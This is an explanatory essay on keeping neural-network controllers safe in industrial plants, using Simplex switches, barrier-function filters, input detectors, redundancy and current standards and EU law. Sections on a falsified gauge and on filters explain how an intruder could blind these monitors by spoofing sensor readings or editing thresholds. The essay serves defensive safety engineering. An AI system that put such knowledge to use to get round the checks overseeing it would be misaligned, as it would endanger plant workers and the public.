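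Take a water tank that must stay below 10 metres. It has a floor area of 20 square metres and an inflow of at most 4 cubic metres a minute, so its level can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute. The simple controller shuts the inlet valve, which takes 5 minutes. The level could rise by another 5 × 0.2 = 1 metre in that time, so the switch must act before the level reaches 9 metres. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the switch must act before the gauge shows 8.7. And if the switch checks the gauge only once a minute, the level can rise another 0.2 metres between checks, which lowers the limit to 8.5. In general,

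switching level = H − r(T + Δ) − e,

where H is the highest permitted level, r the fastest rise, T the time the simple controller needs, Δ the time between checks and e the largest gauge error.

The proof is short. If the gauge shows less than 8.5 metres, the real level is below 8.8. At the next check it is below 9, and if the switch then hands over control, it stays below 10. This proof does not depend on the network's behaviour, so the tank is safe even if the network has a backdoor, an adversarial example makes it demand full inflow, or someone has retrained it.

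The argument depends on the plant. If adding a second inlet pipe lets the level rise by 0.3 metres a minute, the same switch could let it reach 10.6 metres. Switching at 8.5 metres instead of 9 also gives up 10 cubic metres of storage, though a gauge accurate to 0.1 metres would recover 4 of them. The switch needs to return control to the network at a lower level, perhaps 7.5 metres, because otherwise the two controllers could alternate every few minutes.

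Some switches check the network's next action as well as the state of the plant, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) switches to the simple controller only if that action could lead, within one time step, to a state from which the simple controller might fail. If the gauge shows 8.6 metres and the network's next action would hold the level steady, this switch would allow it, whereas a switch based only on the level would already have handed control to the simple controller. The plant can use more of the tank, but the switch relies on a prediction. If the valve responds late and the level rises by 0.2 metres, the level could peak at 10.1 metres.

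The same design includes a module that retrains the network by reinforcement learning. Retraining does not invalidate the Simplex guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the network's weights. The tests used an artificial pancreas and a rover crossing a field of obstacles. Neither is much like a refinery, so engineers would still have to measure how often the switch took over in their own plant and what was lost when it did.

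No single number can serve as the switching level for a moving vehicle, so *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that calculates, while the vehicle is driving, every position it could soon reach. If that set touches an obstacle, or the positions another vehicle could reach, a controller designed to avoid collisions takes over. Sasaki and colleagues compared calculations of this kind for whole runs of a machine, but this one starts from the current state and looks only a short way ahead. If the calculated set is too large, the vehicle stays safe but brakes unnecessarily. The paper describes the switching logic as the key challenge in any Simplex system.

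### A falsified gauge

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones, with both controllers receiving all the necessary sensor data. If a fault or an attack makes the complex controller behave dangerously, the switch detects this and hands control to the other controller. But the switch cannot detect an attack that falsifies the sensor data.

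Suppose an intruder makes the tank's gauge show a constant 6 metres. The network keeps filling the tank, but the simple controller never starts because the reading stays well below the switch's threshold of 8.5 metres. If the real level is 8.7 metres, it could reach 10 metres in six and a half minutes. This could happen even though the switch's code is correct, because the proof covers only gauge errors of up to 0.3 metres.

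A second gauge helps only if the intruder can't falsify it in the same way. One option is a float switch at about 8.9 metres, wired directly to the inlet valve's motor and not connected to the plant's network. It would start closing the valve whatever the main gauge showed. An intruder who controlled the valve could still hold it open, so a plant might add a second valve or an overflow pipe, which needs no sensor. The switch's settings need the same protection, since someone could disable it by changing 8.5 to 85.

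Independence matters for accidents too. If two gauges each fail to show a high level 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as ice, both fail about 0.1% of the time, ten times as often. These percentages mean little against an intruder, because what matters then is whether one break-in gives access to both gauges.

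### Filters that change an action

A filter leaves the network in control and changes only its dangerous commands. The simplest kind is a set of fixed limits chosen by people, like those on the neural controller at Big West's refinery. Fixed limits can block safe commands, because an inflow that is dangerous when a tank is full may be harmless when it is empty.

A better filter tightens its limits as the danger approaches. For the tank, the rule could be that in the next minute the level may rise by no more than

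0.1 × (9 − level).

This allowance shrinks to zero at 9 metres, so the level never passes that point. Control engineers call 9 − level a barrier function. The table shows the effect when the outflow is 1 cubic metre a minute and the network outputs an inflow command of 3.5.

| Level | Permitted rise in a minute | Highest permitted inflow | Inflow after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.3 m | 7 (the pipe supplies at most 4) | 3.5 |
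| 8 m | 0.1 m | 3 | 3 |
| 8.5 m | 0.05 m | 2 | 2 |
| 9 m | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If engineers changed the 0.1 to 0.01 to be more cautious, the filter would cut the inflow to 1.6 at 6 metres, with three metres of the tank still free. TR 5469 warns that limits can restrict a model so much that it merely mimics the limiter, which removes the reason for having the model.

The filter in the table also relies on the valve reaching its new setting within a minute. With the slow valve from the earlier example, the filter would have to start reducing the inflow several minutes sooner. TR 5469 advises against simple output limits for equipment that responds with a delay. It also points out that barrier methods usually don't steer a plant back towards safer conditions, and suggests using them to trigger a conventional controller that does. A plant can therefore combine a filter with a Simplex switch.

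Filters tend to need more sensors than a simple switch does, which gives an attacker more readings to falsify. If the outflow meter showed 3 cubic metres a minute while the outlet was shut, the filter would allow too much inflow. The level could then rise from 9 metres to above 10 in about 11 minutes, even with an accurate level gauge.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The switch and the filter both need a known limit, such as 10 metres. A network that inspects photographs or forecasts breakdowns may have no such limit, but a detector can still check whether its inputs resemble its training data and, if they don't, pass the decision to a person or a conventional system. This check is useful because, according to TR 5469, engineers typically cannot verify how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs that have drifted.

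The crudest detector compares each reading with the lowest and highest values in the training data. These limits are especially likely to miss gaps in the training data when a model has many inputs. They would accept the tank's inflow of 3 with a pump current of zero, whereas principal component analysis would detect the missing current.

Engineers can also use the model's own confidence, but classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, as in the commutator tests by Dong and colleagues.

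Even a good detector guarantees much less than a Simplex switch. A network can be wrong about a familiar input, and an adversarial example may look familiar. The network may also be right about an unfamiliar input, in which case the plant loses output unnecessarily.

On a real plant, Blakely's neural detectors missed most of the disturbed readings, even at a rate that could mean nearly three false alarms a day. At that rate, if each false alarm puts the plant under conventional control for half an hour, at a cost of €500 an hour, the plant loses about €260,000 a year. If unfamiliar conditions arise once a month, operators see about 86 false alarms for every real one, and they may start to ignore them.

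Waiting for ten alarms in a row would remove most isolated false alarms, but it would also delay the handover by up to five minutes. In the tank, that delay would use up another metre of margin. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, but the right threshold depends on trade-offs like this one, which vary from plant to plant.

### Plants without a simple safe state

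Cutting the power can be the fallback for many machines. This works badly for a chemical reactor whose contents generate heat, because the cooling pump and stirrer stop too. Disconnecting a generator may protect it but overload the rest of the grid.

Other safe states are only temporary. If the tank supplies cooling water to a furnace, shutting the inlet prevents an overflow but eventually leaves the furnace without water. At 8.7 metres the tank holds 174 cubic metres, which lasts just under three hours at an outflow of 1 cubic metre a minute. Staff have that long to find another supply or cool the furnace down.

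*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on a draft of TR 5469, lists redundancy as the option for systems with neither a safe fallback nor known safe limits. Several models do the same job and a voting program combines their outputs, with an additional safety reserve where necessary. If three models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if none of the three was trained on winter readings, all of them may fail at the first frost. The presentation suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI to make shared mistakes less likely, though nobody can be sure that these differences remove them all.

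Deciding when to use the fallback can also be hard, even if the fallback itself is simple. A robot that works beside people can usually stop its arm. But if only a camera can show whether a hand is in the way, the monitor has to recognise hands, and no one can write a short, verifiable program for that. A second neural network could do it, but it would be as opaque as the first and just as hard to verify.

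The second network may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each network misses one hand in 1,000. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same hand once in a million. But if the second network misses 30% of the hands the first misses, perhaps because both have trouble with dark gloves, both miss the same hand 3 times in 10,000, or 300 times as often. Adversarial examples that transfer from one network to the other can make joint failures even more frequent.

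TR 5469 allows monitors built with AI but says engineers should consider the monitor's independence from the main model when they justify the design. One of its examples is a simpler network trained on the main model's outputs to predict how far to trust them. This is convenient but makes the monitor less independent, because it learns from the model it is supposed to check.

A different sensor often removes the need to recognise a hand. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams that stops the robot arm when anything interrupts one of them. It also stops the arm for a cardboard box, so the factory loses some output, but the safety argument is much simpler. A neural monitor that needs only a few sensor readings may be small enough for a verifier to prove the required property exactly.

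### The rules in late 2026

Standards and laws differ in how far they let a plant rely on an opaque network for safety. The table compares them as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Opaque network inside the safety function | Is an explanation necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | In use since 2010 | No route designed for learned networks | Sets no AI-specific rule |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 as guidance | Possible if additional methods reduce the risk enough; otherwise only outside | No, though it can help |
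| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Part 3 at committee-draft stage in April 2026 | Part 1 will set requirements | Depends on the final text |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Possible, subject to assessment; detailed AI requirements due by August 2028 | Depends on the requirements still to come |
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Possible if the system meets those duties | Users must be able to interpret the output, but need not understand every weight |

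None of them requires a formal proof of the network in every case. A proof can still serve as evidence, alongside tests and the design of the safeguards.

### What functional-safety standards accept

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, they need additional methods, such as more extensive testing or a monitor. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep-learning models are probably in Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run them can be in Class I.

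It also classifies AI by where a plant uses it. Level A covers AI inside a safety system, and level B covers AI used only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation and behavioural control prevent the AI from affecting the safety function. Level D is the only level with an accepted route for Class III technology, and the only one at which a model may keep learning in service.

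Putting a network behind a Simplex switch does not automatically place it at level D, because the network may change how often the safety system has to act, which is the report's example of level C. Suppose the tank's emergency shut-off fails once in every 1,000 uses. If an ordinary controller triggers it once a year, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a network runs the tank so close to the limit that it triggers the shut-off every day, the tank overflows about once in 2.7 years. The engineers would have to design the shut-off for the worst the network could do, or restrict the network enough that it rarely triggers the shut-off.

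Where absolute proof is impossible, TR 5469 accepts a justified failure-rate target derived from the target for the whole system. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 10,000 uses, for example, engineers need about 30,000 representative tests without a failure, and they may have to repeat them all if the network is retrained.

According to the report, it is currently impractical to require a sufficient explanation of every decision by a Class II system. Heat maps and similar tools can help engineers find behaviour they did not intend, but understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to call it safe, because something unexplained in another layer could invalidate that understanding. The report also mentions extracting what a model has learned and rewriting it as conventional software, much like replacing the tank network with a four-step tree.

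TR 5469 only gives information, but Part 1 of its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safeguards around AI, and for AI that helps to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Comments on a draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, from the Serbian standards body ISS.

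The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this successor. Voting on the edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, covers Class I software, and Class II software that also meets TS 22440, but does not list Class III. However, a BSI draft of Part 3 names all three classes, so the new edition may not exclude Class III altogether.

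The draft of Part 1 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves protective measures to security standards such as IEC 62443. A team that treated safety and security separately could fully verify a switch and still connect it to a gauge whose readings an intruder can falsify.

### What European law requires

The EU Machinery Regulation requires machinery with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space. Engineers could enforce this limit with an action filter. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

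More specific requirements for AI will follow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety standards, says this change came at short notice and long remained contentious.

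The European Commission must now write the AI Act's main technical requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show compliance by following those written for the AI Act. But delays to those standards were one reason for the Omnibus, so machine builders may have little detailed guidance on AI for some time after January 2027.

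For AI in other regulated products, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also start on 2 August 2028. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of the original 2 August 2026. The duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it properly. A supplier could probably meet that requirement with clear instructions, a list of known limitations and a display of the relevant sensors, without fully explaining the network.

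Under the amended definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as quality control, automation or improving performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that finds metal spatter for a grinding robot would not normally be a safety component, but it would be one if it also stopped the robot when a hand came near.

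A verified safeguard can therefore affect a network's legal status as well as its safety. If the tank stays below 10 metres whatever the network does, the tank's owner has a good argument that a network failure would not endanger anyone. That argument fails if the network and the switch rely on the same gauge and an intruder can falsify its readings.

A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can also keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. If a plant retrains a network every month, someone will have to decide when the new weights count as a significant design change.
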